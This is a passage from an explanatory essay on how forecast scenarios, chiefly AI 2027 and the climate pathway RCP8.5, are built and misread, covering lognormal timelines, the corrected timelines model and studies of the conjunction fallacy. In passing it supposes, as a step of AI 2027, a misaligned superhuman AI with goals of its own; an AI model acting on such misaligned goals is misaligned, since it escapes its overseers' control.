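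At the launch, Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten that the story kept its date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year, the single most likely one, and because "it would be annoying to change". He subtitled the post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and the website reported the new median in its first footnote. The authors therefore disclosed the difference on the first day, though a footnote does little to correct the impression a title gives.

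Most of the other forecasters gave even later dates. The table shows their medians at publication for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. In the story, it arrives in March 2027. The ranges are 80% intervals, so each forecaster put a 10% chance on a date later than the end of their range.

| Forecaster | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model | All things considered |
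|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | – | – | 2028 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| Lifland | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| FutureSearch, a forecasting company | – | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Everyone who used a model gave a later date after accounting for what the model left out. Lifland expected AGI in 2031, about a year after the superhuman coder. The post *Thoughts on AI 2027* observed that nobody connected with the project, except possibly Jurkovic, seemed to expect events to move as fast as they do in the story. Alexander suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly that events would move more slowly in four out of five futures.

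That is consistent with "best guess" only if the guess is the lead author's and "best" means the single most likely year. Few people who see a year in a title will interpret it that way.

### Mode, median and mean

The most likely year can come well before the median because waiting times are lopsided. AGI could not arrive before the day of the forecast, but it could take decades longer than expected. Statisticians often describe such waits with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. It has two settings, the median wait m and a spread σ, and three simple formulas:

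mode = m × e^(−σ²)

median = m

mean = m × e^(σ²/2)

As an illustration, suppose a forecast has a median of 3.5 years from April 2025 and a spread of 0.6. These numbers are invented and are not any author's forecast. The mode is 3.5 × e^(−0.36) ≈ 2.4 years, or September 2027. The median is October 2028. The mean is 3.5 × e^(0.18) ≈ 4.2 years, or mid-2029. All three dates describe the same beliefs. The chances for each calendar year are as follows.

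| Year of arrival | Chance |
|---|---|
| 2025 | under 1% |
| 2026 | 12% |
| 2027 | 22% |
| 2028 | 20% |
| 2029 | 15% |
| 2030 | 10% |
| Later | 20% |

With these beliefs, 2027 is the most likely single year, with a 22% chance. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is 34%, so a later date is about twice as likely. Two people who say "most likely 2027" and "probably after 2027" may therefore hold the same view.

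The mode is also a poor choice for a headline date. In this example, 2028 is only two percentage points less likely than the top year, so a slight change in the curve would be enough to make 2028 the most likely. Worse, if the median stays fixed, the mode moves earlier as the forecaster becomes less sure. With the median still at October 2028, raising the spread from 0.6 to 1 moves the mode to 3.5 × e^(−1) ≈ 1.3 years, or mid-2026.

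### A path is less likely than its date

*AI 2027* also says a great deal about what happens on the way, and each further detail can only lower the probability of the whole. For a date and a series of steps,

P(path) = P(date) × P(step 1 given the date) × P(step 2 given the date and step 1) × …

No factor is greater than 1, so the product never rises as the list grows. Lifland told AXRP that the team forced itself to name the goals that a misaligned AI would have, and that he gives this particular guess perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Suppose it is 15%, and invent the rest. If superhuman AI arrives in 2027, let the chance be 50% that China has stolen the leading model, 60% that the AI is misaligned, and 60% that the company races on regardless. With the 22% from the example above, the chance of the path is

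0.22 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.15 × 0.60 ≈ 0.006

or about 1 in 170, and this covers only four steps of a story with dozens. The date alone is 37 times as likely as the date with these four steps. (Readers often feel the opposite, for reasons that psychologists have studied.)

The steps need not be independent, and one can make another more likely. Lifland pointed out that if companies automate coding soon, AI progress must have needed less computing power and ingenuity than many people thought, which also makes rapid progress from there to superintelligence more likely. Suppose each of these has a 30% chance on its own. If they were independent, the chance of both would be 9%, but if the first raises the chance of the second to 60%, the chance of both is 18%. Multiplying the separate chances of twenty plot points therefore usually understates the chance of a coherent story, although the story will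 still be very unlikely.

Lifland explained that a scenario built by choosing the most likely event at every point would probably have fewer surprises than the real future. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of some extraordinary event. In any given month, the most likely outcome is that none happens, so a writer who always chooses the most likely outcome will never include one. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of no such event is 0.97³³ ≈ 37%, so at least one will probably happen. The team tried to include a realistic number of surprises, and Lifland thinks they probably still included too few, though each one they added gave critics another improbable event to point to.

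Lifland says the team wrote what it thought most likely for the main points, such as the date, misalignment and government involvement. The team filled in the rest knowing that most of it would be wrong.

### The models behind the forecast

The website has five research supplements supporting the story, which the authors used in different ways. They estimated computing power early and put the estimates directly into the text. The supplement on AI goals began as a list of hypotheses, from which they picked the one they thought most likely. The forecasts of timelines (when AI would automate coding) and takeoff (how quickly superintelligence would follow) came late, when changing the dates would have meant rewriting much of the story. The takeoff forecast helped the authors space the milestones, but Lifland described both forecasts as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning.

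The timelines forecast used two methods. The first extended a trend measured by METR, a group that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes successfully 80% of the time. In early 2025 the longest horizon was 15 minutes. METR found that horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 and every 3.5 months since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months for the forecast.

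They also had to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic said a month and a half of human work, while Lifland said ten years, because METR's tidy tasks are easier than real ones. At 2,000 working hours a year, ten years is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, or a little over 16 doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, that takes about 73 months, until the spring of 2031. At METR's long-run pace of 7 months per doubling, it would take until late 2034.

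The date comes much earlier if progress accelerates. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to a "superexponential" trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then form a geometric series:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) ÷ (1 − 0.9) ≈ 37 months

This gives a date of spring 2028. The choice of curve moves the date by three years, before counting the model's other parts, such as AI's help with AI research.

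The second method starts from the year in which AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. It then adds time for everything the benchmark leaves out, such as handling very large codebases or working without ready-made tests. At the 2024 rate of progress, Lifland's median estimates for these gaps add up to about 43 months and FutureSearch's to about 75. FutureSearch allowed 18 months for learning to work without outside feedback, compared with Lifland's 6, and almost three times as long as he did for unforeseen obstacles. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's explanation of its later date, stresses that even a small project requires many decisions, such as which approach to try first and how to divide the job among many agents. These estimates are judgements about abilities no machine had yet shown, and no data available in April 2025 could have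 settled them.

### The critique of the timelines model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes on forums as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model, based on a reading of its code. The sharpest objection concerned the accelerating curve. The series above never adds up to more than 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, however many terms it has, so on this curve the time horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029 whatever its starting value, even if today's horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes.

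*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but the date still depends on two numbers, and the original model treated one of them, the 10%, as if it were known exactly. Changing it to 5% moves the limit from 45 months to 90, or late 2032.

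The team gave two reasons to expect acceleration. It argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. It also argued that skills such as planning and correcting mistakes carry over from one long task to another, so going from a 1,000-year task to a 2,000-year task should be easier than going from one minute to two. Titotal was sceptical, partly because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of hour-long ones.

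The argument from infinity is reasonable, but it shows only that the curve must bend upwards eventually, and a forecast for 2027 needs it to bend early. Lifland's intuition is that strong acceleration begins with tasks that take weeks to months. When he wrote down his estimates without looking at what they implied for the model, they suggested that its curve was too steep at short horizons. The team conceded that its thinking in April had been "underdeveloped", but said it should have given acceleration more than a 45% chance. Lifland later put the chance at about 90%.

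Titotal also tested the model against the past. Two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted METR's measurements about equally well, yet by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The team agreed and said the passage would have fit on its own blog. This is probably the most important point in the exchange, because the data available in 2025 were consistent with very different futures, and the forecasters had to use their judgement to choose between them.

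Running the model backwards exposed an outright error. The model includes a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research, which starts at 1.1 and reaches 8.5 with the superhuman coder. For earlier years the code gave multipliers below 1, as if AI tools had once made research slower than having no tools at all. Lifland had meant to interpolate the extra speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. Halfway along, the difference is large:

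intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

in the code: √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

The model therefore had AI speeding up research far too early. Correcting this one line made the median date for the superhuman coder about nine months later.

Other complaints were about presentation. Kokotajlo and Alexander had shared a graph from the website as new results came in, but it did not come from the model. The team apologised and admitted that the curve also contained a bug. The team thought titotal made too much of the graph, though, because the model's central path rose more slowly in 2025 and would have made the new results look even better for *AI 2027*. Titotal also found that the simulation did not directly use a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, though the write-up featured it prominently. The forecasters had entered their own estimates instead. The team defended such adjustments as normal in forecasting,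 agreed that the write-up was unclear, and dropped RE-Bench from its next model. It also added a disclaimer to the old model saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

The team paid $500 each to two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson. After the team made all their corrections and a few of its own, the median of the time-horizon model with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team calls this normal for a young field, but it is a large correction to a model that readers had taken as support for the date, even though 30% is far from negligible. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the model that replaced it in December 2025 put full automation of coding another three to five years later than the old one had. By the following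 spring, the authors had moved part of the way back toward the earlier dates.

The corrections changed the authors' own forecasts less, because they had never relied on the model alone. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was already 2030 when his model's was 2027, because he suspected the model was missing things that would cause delay. By July 2025 he had moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections. They affected the story's date even less, because it came from Kokotajlo's judgement in early 2024, before the model existed. It is therefore wrong to cite the model as the calculation that produced 2027.

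Titotal and the team never agreed on what such a model is good for. Titotal thought people were basing life decisions on it, and advised them to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The team replied that the alternative to a rough model is "vibes". They argued that someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to assume something about when AGI will arrive, and that ignoring the question amounts to assuming it is far away. They did not object to robust plans, as long as those plans would also hold up if AGI came soon.

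## Why readers take a detailed scenario as likely

Adding a step to a story can make it seem more likely, because the step helps explain how the outcome could happen, even though it can never make the story more probable. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested more than 3,000 people for the error of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. The participants included 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and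 a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very high answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

The forecasters also gave a higher chance to a 30% fall in American oil consumption when the question mentioned a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.36%) than when it didn't (0.22%). Among 245 students, the average estimate was 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

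The forecasters' higher estimate was still below 1 in 200. The story made the event seem more likely, but it did not lead them to expect it. Detail alone therefore probably doesn't explain why someone goes from thinking an event could happen to thinking it will.

### Why a cause helps

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely the two are together. The first number is usually much higher, and it pulls the second one up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an invasion has a 1% chance, that it would lead to a break in relations 40% of the time, and that the chance of a break without an invasion is 0.1%. Then

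P(invasion and break) = 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.4%

P(break) = 0.4% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.5%

A forecaster who reads about the invasion has the 40% in mind and may not bring the estimate down far enough.

The same numbers could also mean that the scenario helped readers by reminding them of a possibility they had overlooked. Forecasters who saw only the break may have answered about 0.1% because they had not thought of an invasion of Poland, in which case the others would have been right to say 0.4%. No forecaster saw both questions, so the experiment cannot show which group was further off.

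That can't be the whole explanation, because people make the error even when the extra detail tells them nothing new. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Everyone knows that older men have more heart attacks, but 65% of the students still gave a higher figure for the second percentage. Small changes to the question made the error much less common.

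| Version of the question | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, with a separate question about how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers of men out of 100 | 25% |
| Numbers of men out of 100, with the separate question about age | 11% |

Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued many such errors can be "made to disappear" by asking about frequencies. In this case, asking about frequencies made the error much rarer but did not eliminate it. Frequencies are also harder to use for the arrival of superhuman AI, because it happens only once. A forecaster can still ask in how many of 100 imagined futures it arrives by 2027.

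Statistical training helps mainly when people can see both statements side by side. Only 28% of a group of advanced students who had taken statistics made the error in the heart-attack question. But in another problem, when each person saw only the longer or the shorter statement, trained and untrained people answered alike. Readers of *AI 2027* likewise see the detailed story without a less detailed version to compare it with.

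Expert knowledge of the subject might protect readers better. Tversky and Kahneman found far fewer errors when the details clashed, as with a man who finds music boring but plays jazz as a hobby. A specialist in Chinese computing who finds one step of *AI 2027* implausible may judge the whole story less likely than its date alone, while a newcomer sees nothing wrong. The psychologists designed their experiments to bring out the error and added only a clause or so to a short statement, so the results don't show how strong the effect is in a long document. More detail might keep making the story more convincing, or it might give an informed reader more to object to.

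### Supposing something is true

The conjunction fallacy doesn't explain well why readers took RCP8.5 as likely, and another line of research fits better. The scenario is detailed, but many of the people who used it never saw its population of 12 billion or its tenfold growth in coal, and those who did had more reason to doubt it.

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked students before the 1976 American election to imagine Jimmy Carter winning it. Imagining the victory made it seem more likely. The first of two experiments had 97 participants. Earlier researchers had found the same effect when people explained how an event might happen, and attributed it to the causal links those people came up with. Carroll thought the effect might occur simply because the event had become easier to picture.

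In his 1991 review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, the psychologist Derek Koehler argued that people who explain or imagine a possibility temporarily assume it is true and see how well it accounts for the evidence. Meanwhile, they look at the problem differently, search for different information and neglect the alternatives. Koehler concluded that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true raises their confidence in it.

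Using a scenario is such a task. A hydrologist who spends three years working out what RCP8.5 would do to a river has to treat its emissions as given throughout. If Koehler is right, that could make the emissions seem more likely, even to someone who knows they are an assumption. Nobody seems to have tested this on climate researchers, and it would be hard to rule out the simpler explanation that they had seen RCP8.5 called "business as usual" in other papers.

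### Giving forecasters scenarios

Some researchers hoped that scenarios would make forecasters less overconfident. People who forecast from a graph tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and a pair of stories about very good and very bad outcomes might remind them how much could change.

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, tested this with 68 business students on a forecasting course. The students saw 20 weeks of sales for each of six phones and tablets and forecast the next week. The researchers made the sales figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. One group saw only the graphs. The other two also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, in mild or strong language.

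| Group | Average error, in units |
|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 |
| Forecasting software | 10.7 |

The scenarios made the forecasts worse and did not reduce overconfidence. Goodwin and colleagues found that students with scenarios reacted more strongly to the latest week's sales. In their statistical model, sales 20 units above average in the latest week raised a student's forecast by about 21 units without scenarios and by about 30 with them. The students seem to have believed whichever scenario matched the latest movement and discounted the other. They still rated the scenarios' usefulness at more than 4 out of 5.

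The test put scenarios at a disadvantage because the sales were random, so no story could contain useful information about them. A scenario about AI or emissions may contain real information. The way the students chose between the stories is still worrying, because readers may judge these scenarios the same way. Someone may find *AI 2027* more convincing in a month when impressive new models come out than in a quiet month, though one month provides little evidence about when superhuman AI will arrive.

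Other experiments also provide little evidence that scenarios make forecasters less confident. Goodwin and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios made people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, Önkal, Sayım and Gönül (2013) also found greater confidence, using forecasts given as ranges. But there is some evidence that people become less overconfident when they write the scenarios themselves.

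Seeing a second scenario can also change how people read the first. In two experiments on product sales and a stock index, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019), in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, asked people for forecasts that assumed a best or a worst case. People who had also seen the opposite case gave more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them. This finding is about what people think would follow from a scenario, not how likely they think the scenario is, but it suggests a drawback to presenting futures in contrasting pairs, such as RCP8.5 with RCP2.6 or the race with the slowdown.

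### How people read "unlikely"

Scenario makers and assessors often express likelihood in words. The IPCC, for example, reported that the likelihood of scenarios such as RCP8.5 was considered low. It defines some likelihood terms numerically, with "very likely" meaning a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" a probability below 10%.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, had 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability each was meant to convey. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Without numbers in the sentences, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%. Letting readers consult the panel's scale helped only slightly. Printing the official range beside each term helped more. It cut the share of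 estimates outside that range from 53% to 41% and lowered the median for "very unlikely" to 17%.

Some awkward test sentences, such as one that called it very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent, may have made the results worse. But a later study in 24 countries also found that readers' estimates shifted towards 50%. Fordham University reported that adding numbers in that study doubled how often readers interpreted the most extreme terms correctly.

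In the invented example of the coastal town, the advisers gave the high-emission scenario a 5% chance, which put the overall risk of a flood at 23.5%. A resident who heard "very unlikely" and took it to mean 33% would calculate the risk as 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.33 ≈ 43%, nearly double the advisers' figure, despite remembering to weight the scenario by its probability.

Two phrases for the same probability can also give readers different impressions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments, with 4,150 participants, comparing "unlikely" with phrases such as "a small probability". Readers took both to mean roughly 15 to 25%. But when 481 British people used a graph of modelled sea-level rise to choose an "unlikely" amount, 60% picked one that no model had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility".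 Participants were also more inclined to think that a scientist who said "unlikely" disagreed with other scientists.

Calling a high-emission scenario "unlikely" might suggest that no evidence supports it, while giving it "a small probability" draws readers' attention to the chance that it will happen. Because neither wording is neutral, it is harder to correct one misreading without encouraging another. In one experiment, Juanchich and colleagues also varied the emissions behind the projections. They measured concern and perceived scientific support, but did not ask whether people thought the world would follow that emissions path.

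Even people who use probability words at work may not agree on what they mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One of them thought an avalanche was "likely" if 8 slopes in 100 would release one.

### Readers of climate and AI futures

No published experiment appears to have tested whether reading about RCP8.5 or *AI 2027* makes people think those futures are more likely. Several recent studies have tested similar questions, with mixed results.

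*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested personalised letters from two futures, one in which society acts on climate change and one in which it does not. Among 1,654 participants, those who read the letters thought the good future less likely than the control group did. If picturing an event always made it seem more likely, the letters should have made the good future seem more likely. The researchers had not planned this analysis and advised caution.

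The closest evidence for AI comes from Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, who surveyed 89 people at a talk about a book, co-written by Soares, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while among self-described experts none raised it and 20% lowered it. This fits the idea that people who know more about a subject are less easily swayed, but the experts may simply have heard the arguments before. There was no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and the event included arguments and questions as well as a story. The question was about the risk if AI development went ahead unimpeded, so even a very high answer was conditional.

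A date alone seems to have little effect on readers. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told groups of Americans that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that the two earlier dates did not cause significantly more alarm than 2060. The sample was large (2,440 adults, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*), but the study tested a short paragraph with a year in it, which is very different from a story that follows events month by month.

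A good test would separate the effect of the story from the effect of the information in it. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) presents people with the same evidence either as balls drawn from an urn or as clues in a story about thefts in a small town. Researchers could do something similar with *AI 2027* by giving one group the story and another a plain list of its claims and reasons, then asking both groups how likely superhuman AI is by a given year.

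### Persuasive or checkable

Critics of vivid AI stories worry that readers will mistake detail for evidence, and Tversky and Kahneman had the same worry about scenarios in general. They wrote that an analyst who adds plausible causes to a scenario makes it more convincing but less probable, as a lawyer does to a case by filling in guesses about a motive. They thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but could be "highly misleading" as the main way to judge probability.

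One of their reasons, which applies particularly well to AI timelines, is that scenarios favour outcomes that need a series of likely steps over outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. A plan with ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, succeeds 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. Failure is nearly twice as likely, but no single story of failure looks convincing because each step fails only 10% of the time. Similarly, a chip shortage, a war, new laws or an unforeseen technical problem could delay superhuman AI beyond 2027. Each would make a less convincing story than *AI 2027*, even if together they were more likely.

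Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that detail makes a forecast checkable, whereas a vague one can never be wrong. Tversky and Kahneman partly agreed. They thought a forecast of 6 to 9% inflation could be more valuable than one of 3 to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. The public may not favour wide ranges either, since Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019), in *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals may be more likely*, found that people perceive them as less certain. But Tversky and Kahneman added that a hypothesis loses value if it is nearly certain to be refuted. By that standard, the dates and main claims of *AI 2027* are worth checking one at a time, but the complete story, which Kokotajlo and colleagues expected to be wrong in most details, is too specific to be much use as a forecast.

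The details that persuade readers are also often different from the ones that help critics. Titotal could find the error in the timelines model because the team had published its code and numbers. The leaked memo and the committee vote make the story more gripping, but Titotal didn't need them to find the error. A story can also persuade someone in an afternoon, years before its predictions can be checked. A reader who changed careers over *AI 2027* in May 2025 had to decide before events could confirm or contradict much of it.

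## Comparing scenarios with what has happened

Enough time has passed to check the early years of both scenarios. A good start makes a scenario more probable only if its rivals would probably have missed, as Bayes' rule shows:

new odds = old odds × P(match if the scenario is right) ÷ P(match if it is wrong)

The coastal town's advisers gave the high-emission scenario a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose the first fifteen years of emissions match it. If a match had a 90% chance on the high path and an 80% chance on the others, because all the paths begin close together, the odds barely move:

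1/19 × 0.90/0.80 ≈ 0.059

That is a probability of 5.6%. If the other paths had only a 10% chance of producing the match, the probability would rise to 32%.

### The match with RCP8.5

After Hausfather and Peters called the business-as-usual story misleading in January 2020, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy of Woodwell Climate defended RCP8.5 in the journal *PNAS*. They found that it matched the world's total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 to within 1%. Hausfather and Peters objected in the same journal, and the three replied. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, the two sides disagreed mostly about which emissions to count and what year to end the count.

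Schwalm and colleagues compared cumulative emissions, a sensible choice for a climate question because warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. But a cumulative total is slow to show a change in the trend. In this invented example, emissions in the scenario rise by 1 billion tonnes every year, while actual emissions rise faster for a few years and then stay flat.

| Billion tonnes of carbon dioxide | Scenario | World |
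|---|---|---|
| Emissions in year 1 | 36 | 36 |
| Emissions in year 15 | 50 | 45 |
| Total, years 1 to 15 | 645 | 650 |
| Emissions in year 45 | 80 | 45 |
| Total, years 1 to 45 | 2,610 | 2,000 |

After fifteen years, the scenario's total emissions and the world's differ by less than 1%, even though the world's emissions stopped growing long before then. Thirty years later, the scenario's total is 30% higher than the world's.

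Schwalm and colleagues pointed out that the pandemic did not disrupt the match they had found. They expected it to cut 2020 emissions by 4.7 billion tonnes, which was more than a tenth of a normal year's emissions but less than 1% of the total since 2005. If a fall that large hardly changes the comparison, a few years of flat coal use won't change it much.

Schwalm and colleagues then turned to future emissions, using the International Energy Agency projections that Hausfather and Peters had recommended as more realistic. The agency projects emissions from energy, so they added emissions from industry and land use (mostly forest clearing). RCP8.5 was the closest pathway for total emissions up to 2030, whether governments kept to current policies or also carried out the ones they had announced. Hausfather and Peters calculated this differently and found both cases closer to RCP4.5 and RCP6,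 for 2030 and for 2050.

Land-use emissions accounted for much of the difference. Hausfather and Peters objected that Schwalm and colleagues relied on very uncertain estimates of these emissions and assumed they would rise, whereas they fall in the pathways. Suppose a scenario has 46 billion tonnes from fossil fuels and 3 billion from land use in 2030, but actual emissions are 42 billion and 6 billion. The totals, 49 and 48 billion, differ by only 2%, but actual fossil emissions are 9% lower than in the scenario. Schwalm and colleagues replied that the amount of carbon dioxide in the air is what matters, that RCP8.5 was the closest match on that measure too, and that land-use emissions had repeatedly failed to peak when projected.

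Each side is right about a different question. The atmosphere responds to total emissions, so a forester estimating carbon dioxide levels in 2030 should count every source. But RCP8.5 is high in 2100 because of coal use, and extra deforestation in the 2010s doesn't make a coal boom in the 2050s more likely.

The land-use figures are also too rough to support a match to within 1%. Modelling teams now screen scenarios against the historical record. A rule from their professional consortium, the IAMC (*Historical Vetting|Emissions|CO2|AFOLU|Land*), excludes a scenario if its land-use emissions are off by more than 20% for 2010, 2015 or 2020, or by more than 30% for 2025. If land use makes up a tenth of all emissions, a 20% error in that part changes the total by 2%, twice the margin of the match.

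The comparison also depends on the end year. By 2050, the agency's projections fell between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5, even with land use added the way Schwalm and colleagues preferred. They still recommended RCP8.5 because the projections left out carbon that warming would release, for example from thawing permafrost. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it is no longer based on how closely RCP8.5 matches the projections.

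In Inside Climate News' *The Worst-Case Scenario for Global Warming Tracks Closely With Actual Emissions*, Duffy limited the claim to "near-term time horizons", meaning planning up to 2050. The pathways differ least in the near term, so an engineer designing a culvert to last until 2040 can use RCP8.5 without much harm, but RCP4.5 would work just as well.

Others dropped Duffy's limit. ICCI's *Emissions To-date Consistent with Worst-Case Scenario for Global Warming*, a summary by a group that works to protect the world's ice and snow, extended a fifteen-year match between emissions and RCP8.5 into an eighty-year forecast. It put the world "on track" with the scenario, added the carbon expected from permafrost, and projected warming of 3.3°C to 5.4°C by 2100.

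Schwalm and colleagues had one piece of evidence about the end of the century, a 2018 paper on long-run economic growth that gave a 35% chance of emissions above those in RCP8.5. A later paper, *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, uses probabilistic projections from the research institute Resources for the Future and puts the chance of exceeding SSP5-8.5 in 2100 well below 1%. Even at the 95th percentile of those projections, emissions are 53 billion tonnes a year lower than in SSP5-8.5. SSP5-8.5 is the successor to RCP8.5 and differs slightly from it, but the newer estimate still makes the 35% figure look much too high.

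### Emissions through 2025

Fossil fuels and industry released a record of roughly 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, up from about 30 billion in 2005, but growth has slowed markedly. Hausfather, Peters and Forster note in their May 2026 post *On the death of RCP8.5* that emissions had grown by 30% in the decade before RCP8.5 appeared. At that rate, emissions would have reached about 51 billion tonnes in 2025 (30 × 1.3²).

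Hausfather and colleagues compare the world under current policies with ScenarioMIP's new Medium scenario, which leads to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. They put RCP8.5 at 1.7°C above that. It would be tempting to credit climate policy and cheap solar power with the whole 1.7°C, but they refuse to, because RCP8.5 was never where the world was heading. The average scenario without climate policy reached about 3.5°C, so they estimate progress at

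3.5 − 2.8 = 0.7°C

The estimate may be slightly low, since modellers ran many of those no-policy scenarios after clean energy had started to get cheaper. It also depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Still, measuring progress from RCP8.5 exaggerates it by a full degree, even though critics mostly accuse the scenario of making things look worse than they are.

### Filtering scenarios by recent data

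In 2022, Pielke, Matthew Burgess and Ritchie used recent emissions more systematically, to filter a large collection of scenarios. For each scenario, they calculated how fast emissions from fossil fuels and industry grow between 2005 and 2050. They kept scenarios whose rate was within 0.1 or 0.3 percentage points a year of a benchmark based on observed emissions and the International Energy Agency's projections. The central warming estimates for these scenarios all fell between 2°C and 3°C in 2100, with a median of 2.2°C.

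In *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C*, Pielke (2026) repeated the exercise in September with observations up to 2025, newer projections and 1,318 scenarios from the IPCC's sixth assessment. The median fell to 2.1°C, and none of the remaining scenarios had a central estimate above 3°C.

The filter is good at ruling out scenarios. For example, if emissions double between 2005 and 2050, they grow by about 1.5% a year, and no benchmark anyone proposes today is close to that. The filter is much less good at choosing among the scenarios that remain, because only 20 of the 45 years it tests are observations and the other 25 are a projection.

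Pielke shows how much depends on the projection. The agency published two in 2025. In its Stated Policies Scenario emissions fall by about 1% a year, and the filter gives a median of 2.1°C. In its Current Policies Scenario they stay near today's level, and the median is 2.7°C. The round figures above show why. If emissions stay at 38 billion tonnes until 2050, the average growth since 2005 is

(38 ÷ 30)^(1/45) − 1 ≈ 0.5% a year

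If emissions fall by 1% a year from 2025, they reach 38 × 0.99²⁵ ≈ 29.6 billion tonnes in 2050, and average growth from 2005 to 2050 is about zero. The two benchmarks fit the data up to 2025 equally well, but the scenarios within 0.1 or 0.3 percentage points of each are largely different.

This also explains most of the apparent disagreement between Pielke's 2.1°C and the 2.8°C of Hausfather and colleagues. Medium assumes policies stay as they were in 2025, so the comparable figure is the Current Policies result of 2.7°C. On Pielke's chart, Medium is just above the plausible range, and Medium-Low is the only one of ScenarioMIP's seven scenarios inside it. The world's emissions are therefore on a path near these two, and which one they follow depends on whether governments do what they have announced.

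The second half of the century is a harder problem because the filter stops in 2050, and after that each surviving scenario follows its modellers' assumptions. The median therefore depends on which scenarios each team submitted. Suppose six surviving scenarios tighten policy after 2050 and reach 2.0°C, while four don't and reach 2.8°C. The median is 2.0°C. If one team submits three more variants of the weaker-policy run, the median rises to 2.8°C without any new evidence about the future.

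The range of 2°C to 3°C covers only the central estimate for each scenario. It leaves out uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds, so a world that follows a "plausible" scenario could still warm by more than 3°C. For the Medium scenario, Hausfather and colleagues give a 5th to 95th percentile range of 2.1°C to 3.7°C, and about a 2% chance of 4°C or more.

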